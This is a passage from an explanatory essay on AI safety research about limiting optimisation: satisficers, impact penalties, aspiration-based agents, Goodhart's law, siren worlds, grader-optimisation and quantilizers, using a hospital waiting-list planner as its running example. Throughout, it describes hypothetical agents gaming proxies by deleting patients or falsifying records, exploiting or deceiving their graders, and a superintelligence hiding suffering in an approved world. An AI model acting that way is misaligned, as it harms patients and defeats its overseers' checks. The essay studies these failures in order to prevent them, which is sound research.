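How far this applies to a real request is less clear. The theorem gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but people don't choose goals by shuffling numbers among outcomes. A manager who asks for 105 names has one particular goal, and counting rearrangements doesn't settle whether that goal favours power. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They list cases where the results are no cause for concern or don't apply, such as an agent whose goals match people's interests.

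The theorem also assumes that the setting affects the behaviour, which may not hold for trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli note that a reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't guarantee that the finished network pursues reward. The training method may also be too weak to be retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the first room of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could send its agent elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method that explores far better, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive methods will generally be more retargetable, which would make the theorem more relevant as AI improves. The theorem itself doesn't depend on this conjecture.

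### Asking for mildness as well

The theorem covers choices that depend only on expected utility, so one response is to make the choice depend on something else. Armstrong tried to specify what that should be by listing properties for a limited satisficer, such as not having large impacts for small gains.

*Defining a limited satisficer* includes several tests that consider the satisficer from the point of view of other agents, each trying to maximise something unrelated. If the satisficer is really limited, these agents should gain little by reprogramming it to serve their own ends or by making deals with it, and they should learn little about the future from finding out that it exists. An agent about to take over the world would fail all of these tests, since the others would have a great deal to gain from changing its goal. Armstrong also suggested giving the agent hypothetical destructive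 powers that it could use at no loss to itself, and checking whether it would use them.

Armstrong was also dropping the fixed threshold. A commenter had pointed out that if an opponent made the target hard to reach, a satisficer would use all its resources to stop the opponent. Armstrong wanted the target to depend on how easy it is to improve the score, so that the agent would settle for less when improvement was hard. People often set targets this way, deciding what is good enough after looking at what they can achieve and how hard that would be.

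Another commenter proposed a simpler design, a satisficer that considers plans in ascending order of effort and harmful side effects and takes the first that passes. If the task is to keep a room at the right brightness, adjusting the curtains comes very early in the order. Launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the search will almost certainly never reach it. Written as a formula, with n(p) for the effort and side effects of a plan p, the agent would

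minimise n(p) subject to U(p) ≥ the threshold.

The commenter preferred a looser order, in which n generally rises but not at every step, because the satisficer would no longer be computationally simple if it had to find an exact minimum.

This fits a weak request well. The lower the threshold, the earlier the search stops, so asking for less produces a milder plan, which isn't true of a planner that returns the highest-scoring plan. But this all depends on n. Another commenter observed that if "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" take about the same effort, the satisficer may choose whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem and said it was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

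### Measuring side effects

An impact penalty tries to measure side effects without a list of everything people care about. In the form given by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

task reward − β × D(s; c).

Here s is the current state of the world, c is a state to compare it with, D measures how far s departs from c, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent rewarded for speed will walk around a vase, because knocking it over would save only a little time. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large.

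Using the state of the world when the agent starts work as the comparison state is the obvious choice, but it can lead the agent to block changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. A hospital planner with the same penalty would have a reason to stop patients recovering and going home.

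Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves that problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent, and the agent is penalised for that difference at every step until the vase breaks. In the hospital, a planner could similarly shorten the list, wait for the monthly count and then delay other patients until the list was as long as it would have been anyway.

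Krakovna and colleagues prefer a third comparison, with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised once for each change, when it makes it, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. This comparison alone misses delayed effects, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it two steps later. To catch them, the method simulates what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing, and compares the two futures.

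There is a separate choice of how to measure the departure. Checking only whether the agent can get back to the comparison state treats one broken vase like a hundred, since neither can be undone. Relative reachability instead takes the average, over all possible states x, of

max(R(c; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where R(c; x) is how easily the agent could get from c to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's path, pushing it into a corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it sideways. If the numbers were 40 states in 100 and 10 in 100, the penalties would be 0.4 and 0.1, while the cruder measure would give 1 for both.

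Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of arbitrary goals. It averages |V_r(c) − V_r(s)| over these goals, where V_r(x) is the best score the agent could get on goal r from state x. Because it uses the absolute value, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters for power-seeking. An agent that had acquired a fleet of lorries could reach more states than before, so relative reachability would not penalise it, but attainable utility preservation would.

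Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of comparison state and measure on their gridworlds. The cruder measure failed to distinguish large effects from small ones whichever comparison state they used. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour when combined with the comparison that skips only the latest action. They call this a bare minimum rather than a complete solution, because there may be bad incentives they did not think of.

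The results also come from very small worlds, where the program can list every state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to such settings, because they need observable states and advanced agents work in places that nobody can observe fully. In a model of the hospital that contained only the list, deleting a name would be a small change that one keystroke can undo. The model would also have to include the patient to account for the treatment missed in the meantime.

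According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing finished systems. But Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents by replacing its arbitrary goals with scores from weaker overseers. They found that the rate of violations in coding tasks and text games closely matched the limit they had set.

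Combining a penalty with a weak request requires choosing β, the penalty's weight. A weak request brings only a small gain, so a large β would make the agent do nothing, while a small one might let real harm through. Ranking acceptable plans by their impact, as in the search from curtains to satellites, avoids this choice. But this method will always return a plan if any is acceptable, even if every acceptable plan does great damage, so it would also need a limit on impact beyond which the agent gives up.

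### Aspiration-based designs

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, combines a target range with explicit safety criteria. Its agents' goals are "aspirations", which are constraints on what should happen. *Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a spaceship's expected position in a week should be a certain point in space, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km. Heitzig and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximise, so they want agents that don't maximise one.

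*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) starts with an agent whose expected total must equal a given target. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. It then picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would overshoot, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After seeing what happens, it rescales the target to fit what is still possible and repeats.

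In their example, an agent at home has a target of 2.5 apples. It can stay in, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving after the market closes. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If it considers staying in and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers public transport, it can reach any average from 2 to 4 that way, so it takes public transport with certainty. If it arrives in time, its new target is 3.75, which it meets by buying three apples with probability 75% and six with probability 25%. Since it arrives in time with probability 2/3, the average is again 2.5.

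Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the method always meets a feasible target on average if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. On any given day, though, the agent comes home with zero, three or six apples. They warn that an agent asked to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature meets the target. Armstrong had described the same mixing of extremes in 2017.

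So safety depends mostly on how the candidate actions are chosen. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* proposes several criteria for choosing them. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If each of k actions leads straight to its own final state, the disordering potential is the natural logarithm of k, which is about 0.7 for two actions and 6.9 for 1,000. An agent that avoids high values will tend to stay out of positions where a malfunction could do a lot of damage. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

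The paper advises against choosing whichever action does best on these criteria, because the design is meant to avoid strict optimisation. Instead, the agent draws candidates at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the combined safety penalty rises. At one setting, raising an action's penalty by one unit makes it about 2.7 times less likely, and raising it by ten units makes it about 22,000 times less likely. This protects against small errors in the criteria. However, every bad action still has some probability of being chosen, and these probabilities could add up if there are a great many bad actions.

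Aspirations can cover several quantities at once, including the probabilities of particular events. The hospital's managers could ask for at least a 90% chance of removing 105 names and at most a 0.01% chance that anyone falsifies a record, but someone has to think of falsified records before setting a limit on them. In 2011 a commenter told Armstrong that omissions might matter less as the list of requirements grows. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, many of them connected, so it might be hard for a plan to meet most of the requirements while wrecking the ones left off the list. Armstrong replied that several thresholds can always be combined into one by scoring a plan on the requirement it meets by the smallest margin. That is true, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point about how much the requirements cover.

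The tests so far measure whether these agents hit their targets, not whether they do less harm. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) trained agents to achieve a chosen average reward. The results were promising when agents chose repeatedly among a few levers with different payouts, but not in gridworlds. Early in training, the gridworld agents underestimated how much reward they could get, so they collected as much as possible at the start of each episode and overshot the target. Later, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode to bring the total back down.

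According to Dumas and Heitzig, the difficulty is that an agent that rescales its target needs accurate estimates of how good its actions are. A maximiser's estimates can be badly wrong as long as it still picks the best action. In a boat-racing gridworld and the lever task, the agents that supplied the estimates had settled on their final behaviour after 100,000 training steps, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling worked as well as a simpler method that subtracts each reward from the remaining target. Rescaling still did poorly on an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit.

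Heitzig and colleagues then switched from learning to planning, in which the agent starts with a model of its world, and they report that this worked much better. The numerical experiments in the paper on multi-criterion aspirations measured computing time in small random environments with two actions per step. They suggested that one part of the method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of quantities in the aspiration, though the paper could not prove a limit. None of the experiments compared the harm done with and without the safety criteria.

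The project also assumes that engineers write the decision procedure by hand, because one that emerged from training might maximise something. This rules out agents made of a single large neural network. A hand-written procedure also governs only the agent that runs it. *Informal introduction* acknowledges that such an agent might cause others to maximise on its behalf, which was half of Armstrong's worry in 2011, but leaves a rule against this outside the project's scope.

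## Why does stronger search widen the gap between the proxy and what was meant?

As a planner compares more plans, the best score it finds rises, and more of that score tends to come from errors in the measure. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it to choose between options. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy.

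*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) illustrates with basketball. In the regressional variant, selecting for height also selects for whatever makes height differ from ability, so a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is only 6′3″. In the extremal variant, the relationship between height and ability breaks down at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

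Deleting names from a hospital's waiting list is an example of the causal variant, because it shortens the list without treating anyone.

The variants need different remedies. If the only problem is regressional, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest score anyway, since it is still the best bet, but expecting less from it than the score suggests. If the problem is extremal, it is better to choose a high-scoring option that isn't too far from familiar cases. Garrabrant thinks we know very little about how to avoid the adversarial variant. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn that the trends they measured in language models may break down once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

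*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that one of the four variants, the regressional one, doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. But it is the easiest variant to work out exactly, and it shows how the gap grows.

### Value plus error

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator applies optimisation pressure to a proxy by allowing only states that reach some threshold. A weak request also sets a threshold, so it applies a little pressure even if the planner picks at random from the plans that pass. The planner adds more pressure if it compares those plans and keeps the best.

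We can measure this pressure in bits. Each doubling of the number of candidate plans adds one bit, so taking the best of 1,000 plans applies about 10 bits, and taking the best of a billion applies about 30.

Suppose the 100 names that the hospital's present routine removes each month all belong to patients it has treated, and the planner considers many alternatives. Their real effects on the number of patients treated average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. Each plan's score also contains an error, which is the hidden cost C from the earlier formula:

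U = V + C.

If the error (C) is independent of the real effect (V) and both follow the same normal distribution, then on average half of any gain in the score is real. More generally, the real share is the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and C. About 24% of the plans reach 105, so meeting the request takes only about 2 bits of selection, whereas a planner that returns the best of a billion plans applies about 30 bits.

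*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the same pattern for any number of candidates, N. The expected gain on the proxy grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), and a fixed fraction of that gain is real. Stronger search therefore finds better plans, but it also widens the gap between a plan's score and its real value.

This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose every plan's error is at least one name, and the chance that it exceeds x names is 1/x². A real improvement of more than 5 names has a probability of about 16%, while an error that large has a probability of 4%. But an error of more than 20 names is about 80 times as likely as a real improvement of that size. A very high score is therefore almost always the result of a large error.

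The table gives the average number of extra patients treated under the two kinds of error.

| How the planner chooses | Extra patients, normal error | Extra patients, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from plans that reach 105 | 4.6 | About 6 |
| Best of 1,000 plans | 11.5 | About 2 |
| Best of a billion plans | 21.5 | Almost 0 |

If the error is normally distributed, the highest-scoring of a billion plans appears to remove 43 more names than the present routine, and half of that is real. If the error is heavy-tailed, the plan typically appears to remove tens of thousands more but treats almost no extra patients. Lowering the target from 105 to 101 would change only the first row. The request sets a minimum score, and the search determines how far the chosen plan exceeds it.

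Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average real value of plans scoring at least t changes as t rises. They note that this could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. If the error is independent of the real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to what it was with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the real value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. So picking at random doesn't help if the demand is extreme, as in the request for a 5-day wait.

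*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a review of such results, optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

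### When the error is not independent

Independence is a generous assumption, since a plan that falsifies records may also take staff away from treating patients. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. When the value and the error are both normal, the real share of a large gain is approximately

(v + k) / (v + e + 2k),

where v is the variance of the value, e is the variance of the error and k is their covariance, which is negative if plans with larger errors tend to have lower value.

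Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the value varies more than the error, which guarantees that the real share is positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. For example, if v is 1, e is 9 and k is −2, the share is −1/6, so a plan that scores six names higher treats one patient fewer on average. Even well-behaved errors can therefore make optimisation harmful if they are large and tend to rise as the value falls.

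In another example, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur in plans with low value. As the threshold rises, the average value of the plans above it falls towards the lowest possible level. At one setting, raising the threshold tenfold cuts that average to about a hundredth. Surprisingly, the value falls faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail, because of how error and value are linked.

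It is hard to know which case applies to a real planner, because the scores are observable but the errors are not. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that score text and are used to train language models. Most of the scores were consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but think the errors are probably not independent of the true value. They also warn that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Results from two reward models are also weak evidence about a hospital's waiting list, where a single software change can remove thousands of names.

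### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong imagined an extreme case of this problem, a search through whole futures. In his scenario, a malicious superintelligence can do nothing except design future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve of a world, it becomes real. The AI therefore designs a "siren world", which wins their approval but hides as much suffering as possible. It can do this because a future is vastly more complicated than any checks people could apply to it.

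Armstrong then argues that siren worlds don't need an AI to design them. If they are possible, a search through all possible worlds will find them. It will also find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but are as good as possible at impressing the inspectors. Armstrong thinks a really good world is unlikely to score that well, because happy people don't spend their time announcing their happiness to possible observers, whereas centrally controlled zombies could do so constantly.

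Armstrong proposes searching less hard. Inspectors could define an acceptable world as one they would call "pretty cool" and pick such a world at random. Deceptive worlds score very highly, but they have to meet such specific criteria that merely acceptable worlds should far outnumber them.

Armstrong gave illustrative numbers in a reply to a commenter. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive, and we choose the highest-scoring world from a random sample. A sample of 10¹⁰¹ worlds would include ten acceptable ones on average, and the chance of it including a deceptive one would be one in 10¹⁹. With 10¹²⁰ worlds, that chance would be about 63%, and any deceptive world would get the highest score. A wide range of sample sizes between these extremes is safe, but we would have to know roughly where that range lies.

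Another commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, and Armstrong agreed that this works better. The chance of picking a deceptive world is then about one in 10²⁰, and nobody has to decide in advance how many worlds to examine.

Armstrong also suggested considering only the worlds that would follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity. That leaves about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world. But this fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that tries to impress the inspectors.

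One objection is that deceptive worlds may not be rare. A commenter pointed out that an AI whose designers got its values slightly wrong could produce a world that looks like a siren world. There are more ways to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right, so these near misses might be common enough to make a random choice unsafe. If they were ten times as common as good worlds that pass inspection, a random choice would pick a near miss ten times in eleven. This is a serious problem for plans that use a powerful AI to reshape the world, but it is less likely to arise in a plan to change a hospital's rota.

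Someone else questioned whether a harder search is worse at all. The world that most impresses the inspectors may not be the best one, but they asked why it should be worse than a random acceptable world. If impressiveness and goodness are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the most impressive world is on average as good as any other. This matches the theorem from Kwa and colleagues, in which extreme selection with independent heavy-tailed error brings average goodness back to its starting point but no lower. Harder search does damage only if impressing the inspectors comes at the expense of something they care about.

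### Limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why such a trade-off is likely. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because the robot could raise its score by taking resources from any that were still above their minimum.

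Suppose a hospital's value is the sum of its scores for speed and aftercare, and limited staffing keeps the sum of their squares to at most 100. The hospital starts with 2.8 for speed and 9.6 for aftercare, a total of 12.4. The proxy measures only speed. Raising speed to 6 leaves at most 8 for aftercare, and the total rises to 14. Raising speed to 9.6 brings the total back to 12.4. Raising it to the maximum of 10 leaves nothing for aftercare, and the total falls to 10.

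The first improvements in speed do more good than harm if the plan is efficient, but a weak request doesn't require an efficient plan. If the managers ask for a speed of 3, a plan with a speed of 3 and an aftercare score of 1 is acceptable, though its total is only 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot may waste resources in this way, the strategy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

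They get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, so it reduces the attributes missing from its proxy only as far as it needs to. Near the starting state, any increase in the proxy then also increases true value, provided that the proxy covers the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning those where a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, speed meets this condition at the start. If the hospital instead started with 8 for speed and 6 for aftercare, even a small increase in speed would lower the total.

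The theorem is good support for asking for only a little more, but it requires the designers to know what people currently care about most. It also shows that the safe region exists but does not give its size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep updating the proxy as the robot works. If the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up, each stage can be an improvement.

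A small error in the proxy can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a valuable final goal and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. The proxy is correct except that it also rewards being at the instrumental goal, at a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it reached the final goal once every 100 steps, it would average a hundredth of that goal's reward per step, whereas staying at the instrumental goal earns a twentieth per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never leaves the instrumental goal.

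### Knowing when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a rule for stopping optimisation before true reward starts to fall. They first tested how often it falls, using small simulated environments that included grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each true reward, they created a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies and optimised each one with increasing pressure. True reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases.

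Their explanation is geometric. We can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid also raises the true reward. But when the optimiser reaches a face, it can't go any further that way, so it slides along the face. This may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

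The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two directions. The optimiser stops when

(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain).

If θ is 30°, the optimiser stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate. Until then, the true reward cannot have started to fall if its reward function is within 30° of the proxy. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline. But it often stopped the optimiser too early, and the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

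The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from a costly but accurate judge such as a human expert. The hospital would need to know in advance how far the length of the list departs from everything the managers want.

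A weak request stops the optimiser at a certain score, whereas this rule stops it when progress becomes slow. The difference matters if the hospital is already working close to its limits, because progress may then be slow from the start, and even the first five names could mean doing something else worse. The rule also needs an optimiser that improves a policy gradually. It can't be applied to a planner that generates a billion complete plans and returns the best, because that planner doesn't improve a plan step by step.

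Marklund and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is the best an agent could do with no information about its environment or people's preferences. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry about what people want, however small, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline on average at some level of optimisation pressure. The theorem assumes that some uninformed policies are better than others. It shows that a useful amount of pressure exists, but it doesn't show how to find it.

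They use a robot to illustrate the danger of going past that amount. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. One controlled by a superintelligence that maximises a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world beyond recognition. In their model, random behaviour is harmless, and catastrophes come from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true value, and recommends testing a proxy under the pressure it will face in use. This is good advice for weak requests because that pressure is easy to underestimate. A measure that works well when managers choose among five ideas has been tested under about two bits of selection, which is poor evidence of how it will perform under 30 bits.

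### Does a planner have to chase the score?

The argument so far assumes that the planner looks for high scores. Alex Turner, who with Tadepalli proved the theorem on retargetable decision-makers, argues that a capable agent doesn't have to do this. Turner criticises "grader-optimisation", a design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part is optimised only for the grade. Such a system is always looking for plans that fool the grader.

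Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing what his mother would rate highly, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the first child learns that plans to spend time near the gym get better ratings, and he does a little less work. If he became superintelligent, he would look for an argument so persuasive that his mother would give him the highest possible rating whatever he did. The second child has no reason to look for one, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

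On this view, the design causes the extreme gap between the proxy and the intended value. An ordinary agent considers a few plans based on its own values, and its mistakes stay small. Someone choosing among three research projects might reject the best one because they were in a bad mood, but that mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

Turner thinks a grader-optimiser that can search a large space of real-world plans would exploit its grader even when given a weak request, such as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry.

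Turner also doubts that choosing at random from the plans above a high threshold would help, for a reason not included in Armstrong's numbers. If building a second AI to persuade the grader takes fewer steps than persuading the grader directly, many more plans will include the second AI, because those plans have more steps left free to vary. With ten options at each step, a trick that needs five fewer steps appears in 100,000 times as many plans. Like the theorem on retargetable decision-makers, this argument doesn't apply to a planner that draws on the hospital managers' own proposals.

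Turner argues that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one once the planner knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against planners of similar intelligence. This argument responds to the objection that a good enough grader should be able to keep up because checking is easier. Paul Christiano made a point related to that objection when discussing siren worlds, asking why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results.

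Producing the second child may also be difficult, because training might give an agent values that differ slightly from the intended ones. Turner accepts that something else could go wrong even without grader-optimisation. Even an agent with good values doesn't escape the problem entirely, because it still has to estimate which plans will work. If it compares a billion of them, it will tend to choose one whose benefits it has overestimated. Turner replies that this problem comes in degrees, and that a sensible agent would have no reason to search so widely.

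We don't yet know whether trained systems behave like the second child. Marklund and colleagues point out that after training, a system isn't explicitly optimising an objective of the kind their theorems cover. But they note that some researchers worry it may behave as if it were, and they leave open when such a system is safe.

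## How much safety survives if the plan is drawn from what the baseline would do?

In the hospital example, drawing at random from the managers' proposals usually produced the Saturday clinic. In the 2016 paper that introduced the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much protection this kind of choice gives.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that the baseline (here the managers) would produce each plan. It ranks the plans by proxy score and works down from the top until it has covered a fraction q of the base distribution. Then it picks randomly among the covered plans, in proportion to how often the managers would propose them. If q is 0.1, a plan in the top tenth that the managers would propose 2% of the time comes up 20% of the time, and a plan below the top tenth never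 comes up. The quantilizer imitates the managers when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring plan they would ever propose.

The table shows how often each method would return the three hospital plans with an expected score above 105. The managers' other proposals, about 79% of the total, all have lower expected scores.

| How the planner chooses | Saturday clinic | Delete patients | Change the software |
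|---|---|---|---|
| As the managers would | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| At random from proposals that pass 105 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The two harmful plans make up about 1% of the managers' proposals, 10% of the choices at q = 0.1, and all of the choices at q = 0.01.

### The bound

Write γ(p) for the probability that the managers would propose plan p, and P(p) for the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The quantilizer drops some plans and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for every plan

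P(p) ≤ γ(p)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the plan's hidden cost, C(p), and add up over all plans. If no hidden cost is negative, the inequality survives:

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the baseline.

If a disaster counts as a cost of 1 and every other outcome as 0, this becomes a limit on the probability of disaster. When the managers' plans lead to disaster one time in 10,000, the plans from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 do so at most one time in 100.

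No other selection rule gets a higher proxy score with the same protection. Suppose a rule picks some plan half the time, although the managers would propose it only once in 1,000 times. If that plan is the only harmful one, the rule multiplies the risk by 500. So a designer who knows nothing about the hidden cost, and wants to keep it within 1/q times the baseline's, must keep every plan's probability at or below γ(p)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within those limits by giving the best plans as much probability as the limits allow. A limit on the average departure from the baseline, such as one based on KL divergence, does not cap each plan's probability in this way.

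In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor reached the same design from a different starting point. She assumed we know only that the proxy doesn't overestimate true value by much on average across the base distribution. If the managers would hardly ever propose the top-scoring plan, the proxy could greatly overestimate its value and still meet this condition, so the plan may be a terrible choice. Taylor showed that the choice with the best worst case is a quantilizer for some value of q, or doing nothing if that quantilizer can't guarantee a positive value.

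### Measuring how weak a request is

A weak request sets a minimum score instead of a fraction, but the same argument applies. Let s be the probability that a plan drawn from the baseline meets the request. A planner that keeps drawing from the baseline until a plan passes returns each passing plan p with probability γ(p)/s, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/s times the baseline's.

This gives "weak" a measurable meaning. A request to beat the managers' median plan has an s of one half, so it can at most double the risk. A request for a result that the managers would achieve once in 1,000 attempts can multiply the risk by up to 1,000. In the hospital example, s is about 21%, so the request can multiply the risk by at most 4.8.

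The size of the improvement, d, is a poor guide to this factor. Asking for five extra names is a weak request if a fifth of the managers' proposals would achieve it, but in a hospital where only one proposal in 100,000 would, the same request could multiply the risk by 100,000.

Nobody needs to know s in advance, because it can be estimated from the number of draws. The planner needs 1/s draws on average to find a plan that passes, so if it has already rejected 10,000 proposals, the request was probably not weak. The managers can also limit the number of draws and have the planner stop without a plan when it reaches the limit. With at most R draws, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most R times the baseline's risk. A limit of 20 would turn a risk of one in 10,000 into at most one in 500, and the hospital's planner would stop without a plan less than 1% of the time.

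The same reasoning applies to a planner that draws N proposals and returns the best one. Choosing this way multiplies the risk by at most N, so the best of five proposals is fairly safe if the managers are, but with a billion proposals the limit is too loose to be useful.

### Single steps or whole plans

These factors multiply when a planner makes several choices in a row. Suppose the managers forget to arrange follow-up phone calls in one month out of ten, independently each month. Missing one call does a patient no harm, but missing three in a row is dangerous. Under the managers, the chance of this in any given three months is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that dropping the calls frees staff to shorten the list, so the plans without calls are exactly the top tenth. A quantilizer that chooses a new plan each month with q = 0.1 will drop the calls every time. This makes the omission 10 times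 as likely in each month, and three omissions in a row 1,000 times as likely.

The alternative is to draw a plan for all three months at once. With q = 0.1, the dangerous sequence then comes up at most one time in 100.

Drawing whole plans lowers performance compared with drawing each action separately. For example, a player might name a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and score that number, with a baseline that picks at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that plays each game separately always picks numbers above 0.875, for an average total of about 1.88. One that chooses both numbers together picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, for an average total of about 1.67. If pairs are harmful only when both numbers are above 0.875, the separate choices make harm 64 times as likely as under the baseline, and the joint choice makes it 8 times as likely.

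The gap between quantilizing each decision and quantilizing the whole plan widens as plans get longer. Over 100 independent decisions whose scores follow a normal distribution, quantilizing each one at q = 0.1 raises the average score per decision by about 1.75 standard deviations, while quantilizing the whole sequence raises it by less than 0.2. A planner that quantilizes whole plans for a long project therefore does little better than the people it copies, unless q is very small.

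Separate choices are much safer if the harm from each step simply adds up. If each month's plan does at most 10 times the harm that the managers' plan would, the total over a year is also at most 10 times theirs. But it is hard to be sure that harm adds up in this way. In an extreme counterexample, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades happened to encode a hostile AI, no single trade would have looked unusual, because the baseline buys and sells equally often. The missed phone calls are a more ordinary example of the same problem.

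Vanessa Kosoy worked out a compromise in 2018 for planners that move through a known set of states. In this version, the hidden penalty attaches to each state the world passes through. The planner maximises

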